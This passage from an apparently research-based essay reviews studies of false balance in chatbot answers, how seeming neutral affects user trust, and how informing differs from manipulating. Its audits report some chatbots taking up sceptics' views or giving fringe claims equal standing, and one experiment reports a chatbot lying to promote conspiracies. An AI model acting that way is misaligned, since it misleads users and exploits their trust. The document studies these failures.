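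Experiments on climate change found the same result. In three experiments by Imundo and Rapp (2021), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the mainstream view appeared alongside them. Whether the contrarian was an expert made no difference.

One explanation is that readers treat the quoted experts as a sample. Suppose a reader's belief about expert agreement is worth ten remembered experts, 8 who support a claim and 2 who dissent, so the reader's estimate is 80%. A chatbot then quotes one expert on each side. If the reader counts them as two random draws from the profession, the new estimate is

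$$\frac{8 + 1}{10 + 2} = 75\%$$

Suppose a reader's belief in the correct answer is equivalent to having heard 8 experts support it and 2 dissent, or 80%. A "balanced" answer that quotes one expert on each side lowers that belief to 9 out of 12, or 75%, and one that quotes five on each side lowers it to 13 out of 20, or 65%. The more thorough the balanced answer is, the more it misleads this reader. A reader with a firmer belief, equivalent to 80 supporters and 20 dissenters, would barely move after one quote from each side (to 79.4%), so false balance should do the most harm to people who know little about the subject.

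The reader mistakenly treats the experts as if they were drawn at random from the profession. The chatbot looked for one expert on each side and would have found them whether the profession was split 97 to 3 or 60 to 40, so the pair gives almost no information about the split. The reader's estimate should stay at 80%.

Stating the true split ought to help even a reader who keeps making this mistake. If the chatbot reports that 97 of 100 surveyed experts support the claim, the reader's estimate rises to 105 out of 110, or 95.5%. One quote from each side then lowers it to 106 out of 112, or 94.6%, a drop of less than a point, compared with 5 points before.

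### Quotes against numbers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether telling readers how expert opinion is actually split protects them from false balance. In his second study, 393 Americans each read one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was in strong agreement on half the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other half, such as the statement that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed).

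Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also saw comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, labelled as such. The comments made statements with strong agreement look more disputed, even though the percentages had already shown everyone how far the panel agreed. For these statements, participants who saw the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements that did divide the panel.

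Koehler asked readers about agreement among economists in three ways. The comments clearly affected answers to the general question of how much agreement there was. They had a weaker effect on the estimated chance that two randomly chosen economists would share an opinion, which readers could have calculated from the percentages (about 87% for the carbon tax). The effect on predictions of how many of 20 more economists would agree was not significant (p = 0.107).

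His earlier experiments with film reviews show a similar pattern. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about a film, then estimated its average score out of 100. Adding an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst lowered estimates for good films by only 1.6 to 4.9 points. In the one experiment that also asked how far the critics had agreed, the excerpts lowered that rating by about 1.1 standard deviations. (Excerpts from the extremes do tell readers how harsh the worst review was, so some of this may be reasonable.)

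Stating how experts split therefore seems to protect readers' numerical estimates of expert agreement better than their general impression of it. Someone might read that 97% of climate scientists agree, then read a paragraph for each side, and later remember the percentage but still feel that the matter is disputed. Koehler had no group that saw the comments without the numbers, so we can't calculate what share of the damage the numbers prevented. He cites other experiments in which information about the weight of evidence did reduce the effect of false balance.

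Koehler suggests several possible causes. People may fail to allow for how the experts were chosen, as in the sampling example. Two opposing comments may also lead people to think of experts as two camps and estimate a split closer to 50:50, or the conflict itself may make them feel less sure. He did not test these explanations against one another. If the two-camps explanation is right, quoting experts in proportion to their numbers should help.

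### Which remedies work

In three experiments reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), 887 people, mostly students in Germany, watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. A viewer who initially estimated support for vaccination at 80% and treated the panel as a random sample would revise that estimate to 69% after the even panel and 81% after the uneven one.

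The lopsided panel didn't reliably protect people's attitudes to the vaccine or their intention to have it, even in the third experiment, where all six guests spoke. In the second and third experiments, at least 80% of participants recalled exactly how many advocates there were, so most had noticed the numbers. Schmid and colleagues didn't report what viewers thought about expert agreement in general, so the panel may have corrected viewers' impression of that agreement without changing their attitudes.

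Two other remedies did help. In one, an advocate rebutted the denier. In the other, participants first read a short warning about what false balance is, which didn't indicate whether the coming debate was an example. Converted to $d$, the warning's effect on people's intention to have the vaccine was about 0.39 in the second experiment and 0.27 in the third, while the rebuttal's was about 0.58 and 0.77. The warning worked about equally well with or without a rebuttal, so an AI answer could use both. Neither fully solved the problem, since participants on average still finished each debate less willing to be vaccinated than at the start.

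Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) found a similar effect for climate change. Falsely balanced coverage lowered readers' estimates of the scientific consensus, especially among supporters of free markets. Warning readers beforehand prevented this effect.

The core of a weighted answer is a *weight-of-evidence statement*, which tells readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. In Imundo's experiments, people gave the contrarian view less weight if they read such a statement after it, according to Northwestern's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. More precise statements seem to help more. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found that a statement with a number raised people's estimates of agreement among climate scientists more than a statement without one.

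But a bare number is fragile. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports how people's estimates of scientific agreement changed after different messages. The control group started at about 72%:

| What people read | Change in estimated agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither message | +0.4 |
| Consensus statement | +19.7 |
| Misleading message | −9.0 |
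| Consensus statement, then misleading message | +0.5 |
| Consensus statement with a general warning, then misleading message | +6.5 |
| Consensus statement with a detailed warning, then misleading message | +12.7 |

The misleading message erased almost all of the gain from the consensus statement. It caused a drop of about 19 points among people who had just read that statement, compared with about 9 among people who hadn't, perhaps because the first group started higher. Even the detailed warning preserved only about two-thirds of the gain. A chatbot that gives the percentage and then presents the opposing view without rebutting it may therefore leave readers' beliefs roughly unchanged.

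Correcting people's impressions of what experts believe is also much easier than changing their own beliefs. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. A single message about the scientific consensus raised perceived agreement among scientists by $g$ = 0.55 and belief in the facts by $g$ = 0.12 ($g$ is a version of $d$ corrected for small samples). On a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, those are gains of about 1.4 and 0.3 points.

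Effects on support for policies are less certain. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that consensus messages weakened belief in a link between vaccines and autism and raised support for vaccination. But the control group had only 43 people, and the published standard errors imply a gain in support of between about 0.05 and 1.05 points. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that such messages raised perceived consensus by about 10 percentage points, but it found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination. People can accept a fact without changing their view of a policy, so this doesn't necessarily mean the messages failed.

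### How often AI answers do this

Few researchers have measured false balance in AI answers directly, and Cheon (2026) says in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* that no one had previously done so systematically across several models. He collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models, and varied how sceptical the user sounded. False balance stayed near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 3, and did not increase when users expressed doubt. With sceptical users, Llama became more assertive about the scientific consensus on climate change, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. Weaker rebuttals could matter even without false balance, because readers depend on them to judge the myths.

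Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, also tested larger commercial systems. Scripted users revealed their views over several messages, asked about climate change, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored each position from 0 to 10, where 10 is the scientific consensus. Answers from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8, even for strongly sceptical users.

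Google's Gemma took a position in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics, but in nearly all of its answers to other users. Timoneda counts an answer that describes both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, so the remaining answers to sceptics may include both false balance and plain refusals. xAI's Grok always took a position, but its answers to strongly sceptical users averaged only 6.8, compared with 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing. It sided outright with sceptics in about a quarter of its answers to them, which is worse than false balance.

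An older audit, *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), found more false balance, partly because it used a broader definition. The researchers asked chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024 and recorded when an answer gave a theory the same standing as verified information. Grok-2 Mini did this often, especially in its joking "Fun Mode". Every chatbot was prone to it on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, where the researchers accept that some questions remain open. One of their example answers had a misleading emphasis because it mentioned possible CIA involvement in its first sentence, but it later told readers that there was no concrete evidence for it.

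Other tests don't measure false balance separately from other faults. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots health questions designed to invite misinformation and judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). They looked for false balance between science and non-science, but the 49.6% also includes inaccurate or incomplete answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports. Good results on vaccines and climate change may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots handle less famous questions.

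NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results warranted more caution, depending on the product.

On this evidence, false balance on famous scientific questions is uncommon in most recent chatbots, and the exceptions are concentrated in particular products and among sceptical users. None of these audits measured what readers believed afterwards. Researchers could test this by showing people four versions of the same AI answer about vaccines and autism, with or without a paragraph for the false view and with or without the true split of expert opinion. Such an experiment would also supply the comparison missing from Koehler's study.

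### Who sets the weights

The main objection to weighted answers is that someone has to decide which questions are settled, and that person may be wrong. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused many of them. A chatbot that reported the earlier consensus would have given Marshall and Warren's view very little weight. AI systems also make their own errors, and a popular chatbot repeats them to millions of people.

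Developers already decide how chatbots handle questions with a known answer. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open language model, lists it as a harm when a chatbot fails to make the scientific consensus on climate change clear. According to EHN's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*, Grok treated climate change as a matter of perspective and presented discredited views alongside mainstream science after xAI adjusted it to seem more "politically neutral".

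Training data also affects how much weight a model gives each view. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) explains that models mostly repeat mainstream science because it dominates technical writing on the internet. The amount of text is a poor measure of the quality of evidence, and people can manipulate it. NPR describes pro-Kremlin outlets that publish large numbers of articles, including at least one outlet that uses generative AI to help produce them.

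One reply to the objection is that giving both sides equal standing also assigns them weights. We can compare the options with a *Brier score*, which penalises a stated probability by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. Suppose a developer treats 100 claims as settled, and 5 of them turn out to be false. An answer that gives every claim 50% gets an average penalty of 0.25. An answer that states every claim with certainty gets 0.05, because the penalty is 0 for each of the 95 true claims and 1 for each of the 5 false ones. Giving every claim 95% gets 0.0475. An even split would score better than certainty only if more than a quarter of the "settled" claims were false.

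This calculation doesn't address all of the critics' concerns, because it treats every error as equally serious and leaves out the possibility that a confident chatbot will discourage future researchers like Marshall and Warren. But a rule of always presenting both sides also has drawbacks. Economists have modelled how special interests exploit such a rule by supplying journalists with false counterclaims, and in their model the incentive to do so is especially strong when the facts are clear. If a developer refuses to weigh evidence, that judgment can fall to the groups that gain most from doubt.

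Another reply is to report the experts' opinion as a fact about the experts. If a 1980 survey had found that most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid, an answer reporting that finding would have stayed accurate after 1984, while an answer stating that stress and acid cause ulcers would not. If the answer also states who was asked, when, and what evidence convinced them, the reader can judge how much weight the opinion deserves and whether it is out of date. A developer still has to choose whose opinion counts, but readers can see that choice.

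Replies that state how much evidence supports each side work well when the question is whether vaccines cause autism. Many large studies have looked for a link, and a chatbot can cite them along with the medical consensus. If the consensus were wrong, readers would know which studies to dispute. Presenting the two sides as equally supported would mislead readers far more than slightly misstating the weight of the evidence would.

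Economists still disagree about how a higher minimum wage affects jobs, so the first reply is much weaker here because expert opinion really is close to evenly split. In Koehler's panel, 38% took one side, 36% took the other, and 27% were uncertain. An answer with one argument on each side represents the two camps about right but leaves out the uncertain economists. The second reply still helps, but it needs care because the panel consisted of economists at elite American universities more than a decade ago, and another panel, or a newer one, might divide differently. A chatbot that gave only one side's conclusion would be making the opposite mistake to false balance.

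The question of whether schools should require vaccination involves both a settled fact and a value choice. The evidence on autism gets the same weight as before, even if the user is asking about policy. But neither reply can settle how much parents' freedom should count against the safety of a child who is too ill to be vaccinated. If 97% of doctors favoured a requirement, that figure would partly reflect their values, on which they have no special authority. A good answer would report that vaccines don't cause autism, give the evidence on how far a requirement raises vaccination rates, and set out the competing values without choosing between them. The hardest part for the developer is deciding where the facts end, because people on both sides often present their values as facts.

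## Trust in answers that seem balanced

When a chatbot gives both sides of the rent control debate, a user may keep the same opinion but see the chatbot as fairer than before. The user may then rely on it more, perhaps for a question it gets wrong.

### Trust, perceived neutrality and trustworthiness

*Trust* is how far a user relies on an AI system or believes its answers. *Perceived neutrality* is the user's impression that the system doesn't favour a side. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves the user's reliance, which depends on how accurate and complete its answers are. Each can occur without the other two:

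| Example | Trust | Perceived neutrality | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant relies on a tenants' union chatbot, knowing it takes the tenants' side but not that it invents eviction figures | Yes | No | No |
| A student thinks a chatbot has no political agenda but ignores it because it keeps making up court cases | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot correctly explains that humans cause global warming, and a user who disagrees dismisses it as left-wing | No | No | Yes |

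Trustworthiness also varies with the task and with instructions that users never see. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a retest of the Washington Post's political questions. With the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit, the results were similar to the newspaper's. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the instructions. One balanced answer is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another company's app.

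If balance earns trust and trust increases influence, balanced answers should be especially influential. A developer could then gain influence by making a chatbot look balanced, whether or not it deserves trust.

### Does balance earn trust?

In *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Nearly all the models seemed left-leaning, even to many Democrats. Most of the topics were questions of values, so the researchers doubt that people were simply mistaking facts for slant. For example, Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

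Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and users saw less slant. The change was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Harrison writes that users rated the neutral answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them.

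This experiment is evidence that a neutral style can increase trust, but the instruction changed several things at once. The neutral answers gave more of the arguments on each side and also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. A developer could add those words without adding any arguments, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra trust the words alone would produce.

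It is less clear whether people prefer a balanced answer to one that agrees with them. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later round of the same research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. But the answers also differed in other ways, and people may be less likely to call an answer slanted if they like it.

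Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, provide a better test because they randomly assigned the answers. Their 7,434 American participants each gave their position on four issues, such as abortion or school vouchers, and rated one AI answer on each without knowing which model had written it. The balanced answers were answers without a verdict, with one short paragraph for each side, a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs, and at most 150 words in total. Here is the average approval of four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval):

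| Type of answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No instruction about sides | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People approved of the balanced answer much more than one that argued against their view, and slightly less than one that argued for it. Their ratings of whether they could trust the AI followed the same pattern but were lower overall. If a chatbot argued for a random side each time, average approval would be about 0.61, and switching to balanced answers would raise it to about 0.69. In Song and colleagues' small experiment, students also trusted the balanced chatbot much more than one that always disagreed with them.

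Balance lowered approval more on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer on abortion than for a conservative one, and liberals' approval was 14% lower for a balanced answer on police funding than for a liberal one. One participant complained that there weren't two sides to school vouchers, and for such readers, a fair paragraph for the other side is a reason to trust the chatbot less.

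### Trust among people with strong conspiracy beliefs

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, expected people with strong conspiracy beliefs to be especially suspicious of a balanced chatbot. They built one called Infobot, which offered eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four led to articles with mainstream views, and four to articles with alternative views, such as claims of a secret agenda or criticism of climate alarmism. Participants had to choose at least four headlines and read a short summary of each article. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I believe that this chatbot is trustworthy". (Despite the wording, agreeing with this statement is a sign of trust, and doesn't show that the chatbot deserves it.)

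The first study included 177 Americans who scored high or low on a general measure of conspiracy belief. The second included 58 people with strong or weak conspiracy beliefs about climate change.

| Average rating (out of 7) | Study 1, strong beliefs (84 people) | Study 1, weak beliefs (93) | Study 2, strong beliefs (23) | Study 2, weak beliefs (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.48 | 4.39 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
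| Attitude towards it | 5.98 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 5.19 |
| Intention to use it | 5.86 | 4.05 | 6.09 | 4.91 |

In both studies, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot roughly one point more, the opposite of the original prediction. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 points in the first study and 0.5 to 1.5 in the second, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

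The studies had no unbalanced chatbot for comparison, so they can't show that balance caused the trust. People with strong conspiracy beliefs might have trusted Infobot because it included views they think the media suppress, in which case they might have trusted eight alternative headlines even more. They might also like news chatbots in general. In the first study they were much younger than the other group, which could affect how they feel about chatbots. Before using Infobot, participants also read that news chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items", so they may partly have been rating the description.

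People could also trust the chatbot without paying equal attention to both sides. In the first study, both groups chose slightly more mainstream headlines than alternative ones, but people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time on three of the four mainstream summaries. They averaged 23, 21 and 13 seconds, compared with 52, 36 and 30 seconds in the other group. They also spent less time on one alternative summary (18 seconds compared with 34), so some of them may have been faster readers. The researchers couldn't compare the groups' reading times in the second study because of a malfunction.

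In the first study, the groups didn't differ in whether they thought humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may have done little to challenge people with strong conspiracy beliefs. The second study therefore selected people based on their beliefs about climate change. Neither study measured whether reading the summaries changed those beliefs.

Dubey and colleagues also found that trust and perceived usefulness predicted a positive attitude to the chatbot, which predicted the intention to use it. Participants answered all these questions in the same sitting, and people who like a chatbot tend to rate it well on everything, so this evidence is correlational. A better test would give people with strong and weak conspiracy beliefs one of three chatbots with the same description: Infobot, a version with eight mainstream headlines, or a version with eight alternative headlines.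 If balance itself increases trust, both groups should trust Infobot most.

### Does trust increase influence?

If trust makes a chatbot more influential, damaging its reputation should make it less so. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that mainstream economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade each person of the economists' view over three rounds, with instructions not to make up evidence.

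A control group saw no message before the conversation. A second group read a general caveat that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump if they were Democrats or Nancy Pelosi if they were Republicans.

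In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read only about the training data and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The stronger message therefore cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who reversed their view completely, from 34% to 22%.

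The messages contained only facts and real photographs, yet they led Democrats to see the chatbot as right-wing and Republicans to see it as left-wing. Because both groups were talking to the same model with the same instructions, a difference in trustworthiness can't explain why the chatbot lost influence.

The experiment is strong evidence that perceived partisan bias reduces influence, but weaker evidence about trust in general. The stronger message lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only $d$ = 0.10. People who read it wrote and argued more, but showed little sign of becoming more dismissive. They seem to have treated the chatbot as a political opponent to debate, which is different from deciding that it's unreliable.

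The general caveat had no detectable effect. The published estimate implies that it cut persuasion by at most about 17%, compared with 48% for Orchinik and Rand's more pointed warning. The wording may explain the difference, because the general caveat mentioned developers' efforts to produce balanced answers, which may have reassured people. The topics also differed, since the chatbot in this study was defending an expert consensus.

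An answer's wording can also change its influence, even when no one tries to alter the chatbot's reputation. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100%, read an AI response to each, and rate them again. The slider couldn't stop at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. They varied how many facts, statistics and sources each response included, and whether it used hedges such as "might" or assertions such as "clearly".

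The researchers measured two kinds of change. A *belief shift* is how far someone moves towards or away from the AI's position, and a *belief switch* is a move to the other side of 50%. If someone's belief in a claim the AI supports rises from 60% to 90%, that is a 30-point shift but not a switch. A rise from 45% to 55% is only a 10-point shift, but it is also a switch. Detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs most overall. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs but produced fewer switches.

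A detailed, moderately confident answer sounds much like a good weighted answer, which suggests that weighted answers could be quite influential. But each response in this experiment took a side, so it didn't test multi-perspective answers. The researchers also varied wording, not trust, so it's unclear whether moderate confidence worked by making the AI seem more honest or in some other way.

People sometimes shifted away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. This happened more when the AI expressed low confidence. A chatbot that hedges too much about the cause of global warming might therefore push some users away from the right answer.

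People also follow inaccurate answers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that in experiments with AI fact-checkers, correct verdicts had medium to large effects on people's trust in news headlines, and incorrect verdicts had smaller effects. Declining to give a verdict can influence people too. Labeling headlines "unverifiable" generally lowered trust in them, whether they were true or false, although the change wasn't always significant.

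### Does balance increase influence?

Stray and colleagues found that balanced answers can improve trust compared with one-sided answers, but they measured approval and trust, not changes of opinion. DiGiuseppe and Robison did measure changes of opinion and found that appearing partisan can make a chatbot less influential, but they varied the chatbot's reputation, not the balance of its answers. Neither experiment shows that making an answer more balanced makes it more influential.

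Adding the other side's arguments also directly reduces persuasion. Suppose a one-sided answer in favour of a rent cap raises support by 0.60 points out of 10 (an invented figure) among users who think the chatbot is biased against their party. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw no message moved about 1.4 times as far as those who saw the strongest one (1.20 points compared with 0.86). If adding an opposing argument completely removed the suspicion, the effect would therefore rise to about 0.84 points. But the leaflet experiments suggest that an unanswered objection lowers support by about 0.25 points, which would leave an effect of 0.59, so the gain and loss roughly cancel out for these users. Users who never suspected the chatbot would have moved 0.84 points after the one-sided answer, so balance would only reduce the effect for them.

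Advertisements that admit a flaw show the same gap between credibility and persuasion, even though they promote a conclusion and an answer without a verdict does not.

Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Users of a nonpartisan AI voter guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, they also reported a greater intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. The guide caused those changes, but trust may not have been the reason, because its users also got different information.

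The argument is more plausible when it covers several questions. A chatbot could earn trust with balanced answers about rent control, guns and abortion, and then give a one-sided answer about a local ballot measure, which the user would have little reason to suspect. None of the experiments above followed users from balanced answers to a later one-sided one, so we don't know how much of that trust carries over.

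Researchers could test whether trust earned by balanced answers carries over to later ones by giving people five balanced or five one-sided answers, followed by the same one-sided answer on a new topic. If it does, people who read the balanced answers should change their views more in response to the last one.

### When more trust is a good result

On factual questions, more trust helps users if the chatbot is more accurate than whatever they would otherwise rely on. Suppose a user gets 60% of factual questions right without help, and the chatbot gets a share $a$ of them right. If the user adopts its answer on a share $t$ of questions, chosen without regard to whether it is right, the user's accuracy is

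$$a\,t + 0.6\,(1 - t)$$

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, increasing the user's trust $t$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the user's accuracy from 75% to 84%. If the chatbot is right only 40% of the time, the same increase lowers accuracy from 50% to 44%. Both chatbots could use the same two-sided format and seem equally fair to the user.

Higher trust is clearly good when it replaces unfounded suspicion of an accurate chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages made people hold on to beliefs despite evidence against them, so reassuring such people would help them learn. The voter guide also seems to have helped, because its users' policy preferences matched their chosen candidates better than other voters' did, a benefit whichever candidate they chose.

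Infobot is more worrying because it gave alternative views half the headlines, which is false balance on the causes of climate change. That split may be why people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted it. The same people might trust a chatbot less if it represented the evidence accurately, even though it would deserve more trust. Hall similarly points out that users may see factually wrong answers as neutral and accurate ones as biased.

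Stray and colleagues argue that broad trust is valuable in itself, because a source that both sides use is better than separate sources for hostile camps. They limited their study to questions of value, where approval from both sides is a reasonable sign that an answer represents each side fairly. They also expect users to object to misleading arguments, which would push developers towards factual answers, but leave this for future research. The debate experiments give reason to doubt this expectation, since participants' sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

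More trust is a warning sign when it rises as much for incorrect answers as for correct ones. Suppose users adopt 60% of a chatbot's correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones. After a redesign that makes the answers look more balanced, they adopt 75% of the correct answers and 45% of the incorrect ones. Users now trust the chatbot more, but they are no better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If they instead adopted 75% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, they would have become better at telling them apart. A developer can't distinguish these results by only asking users whether they trust the chatbot, and would need to include some answers with known errors in the test.

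## Telling informing from manipulating

An AI answer can change a user's opinion and win their trust whether it informs or manipulates them. To tell the two apart, we have to look at how the answer produces the change.

### Four conditions

An answer to a contested question informs the user if it meets four conditions:

- *Truth*: its claims are true.
- *Fair selection*: what it includes, and the weight it gives each part, fit the evidence.
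- *Inspectable reasons*: it works through reasons that the user can examine and reject.
- *Openness*: the user would not object on learning how the developer or the AI system composed it.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that evictions fell in one city after a rent cap. The claim is true only if evictions did fall. To select evidence fairly, the chatbot must also mention a second city where a similar cap made no difference, if there is one. The user can inspect the reasons only if they know which study the claim comes from. The chatbot isn't being open if it picked the first city because a tenants' group paid its developer.

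These conditions draw on philosophers' accounts of manipulation. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it is focused on something that hardly matters to the choice. On this account, a true but trivial point at the top of an answer can be manipulative. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, with manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage someone's decision-making. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise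 and also shame the client about their body.

An answer can fail a condition without manipulating anyone. For example, a chatbot that gives an out-of-date figure by mistake has misinformed the user, not manipulated them. Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, and it is unclear whether AI systems have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, describes an alternative by Michael Klenk that suits chatbots better. In Klenk's account, manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method reveals real reasons. That would cover a developer who trains a chatbot to win users' approval and never checks why they change their minds.

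### Objections to the conditions

Truth is the easiest condition to defend. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. When its instructions allowed lying, the chatbot could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants whose chatbot promoted the theory also reported more trust in AI than those whose chatbot argued against it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

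But that remedy probably works so well because there is little good evidence for most conspiracy theories. By contrast, a chatbot can make a strong case for or against rent control using only true claims. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a report on two large persuasion studies, includes the warning that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

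Fair selection is meant to deal with omission, but the usual objection is that no selection is neutral, because every answer has to put one side first and leave some studies out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. The surgeon has to mention one first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. Some people conclude that if influence is unavoidable, there is nothing wrong with choosing its direction.

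The encyclopedia replies with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes. Developers can also reduce the influence they can't avoid, for instance by randomising which side comes first.

The objection is stronger on questions of value, which evidence cannot settle. On these questions, fair selection can require only that the factual claims fit the evidence and that informed people on each side accept how the answer presents their case.

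*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion in a way that is close to the demand for inspectable reasons. But users may not inspect reasons even when they can. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and hardly anyone would check that many. El-Sayed and colleagues think that rational arguments in terms the user can't understand amount to disguised manipulation, and making too many claims for the user to check is arguably similar.

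This condition can also be too strict. Most readers can't evaluate a climate model and can reasonably rely on what nearly all climate scientists conclude. Appeals to emotion aren't always manipulative either. A true story about one family's eviction can help a reader understand what housing insecurity is like, even though it doesn't show how common evictions are. A workable version of the condition would require an answer to give its sources and make few enough claims that a user could check the important ones.

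Manipulation is often defined as hidden influence, the opposite of openness. We can test whether influence depends on being hidden by telling people about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, who each talked to a GPT-5.6 model that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only what they were told about it differed. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

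A smaller effect after disclosure doesn't prove that the original influence was manipulative, because people may discount good arguments along with bad ones. For example, people became harder to persuade of the economists' consensus when DiGiuseppe and Robison told them that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Users can also fail to object when they should. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several perspectives, cites evidence that users prefer some conversations that could distort their beliefs to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant. And some manipulation is open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone.

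One way to reduce these problems is to describe the procedure to users without revealing which side it helped. Someone who doubts that humans cause global warming will probably object to "an answer that favours mainstream science" but might accept the rule "say how many qualified experts hold each view". If people on both sides accept a rule before they know its result, their later complaints are probably about the result.

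### Direction and procedure

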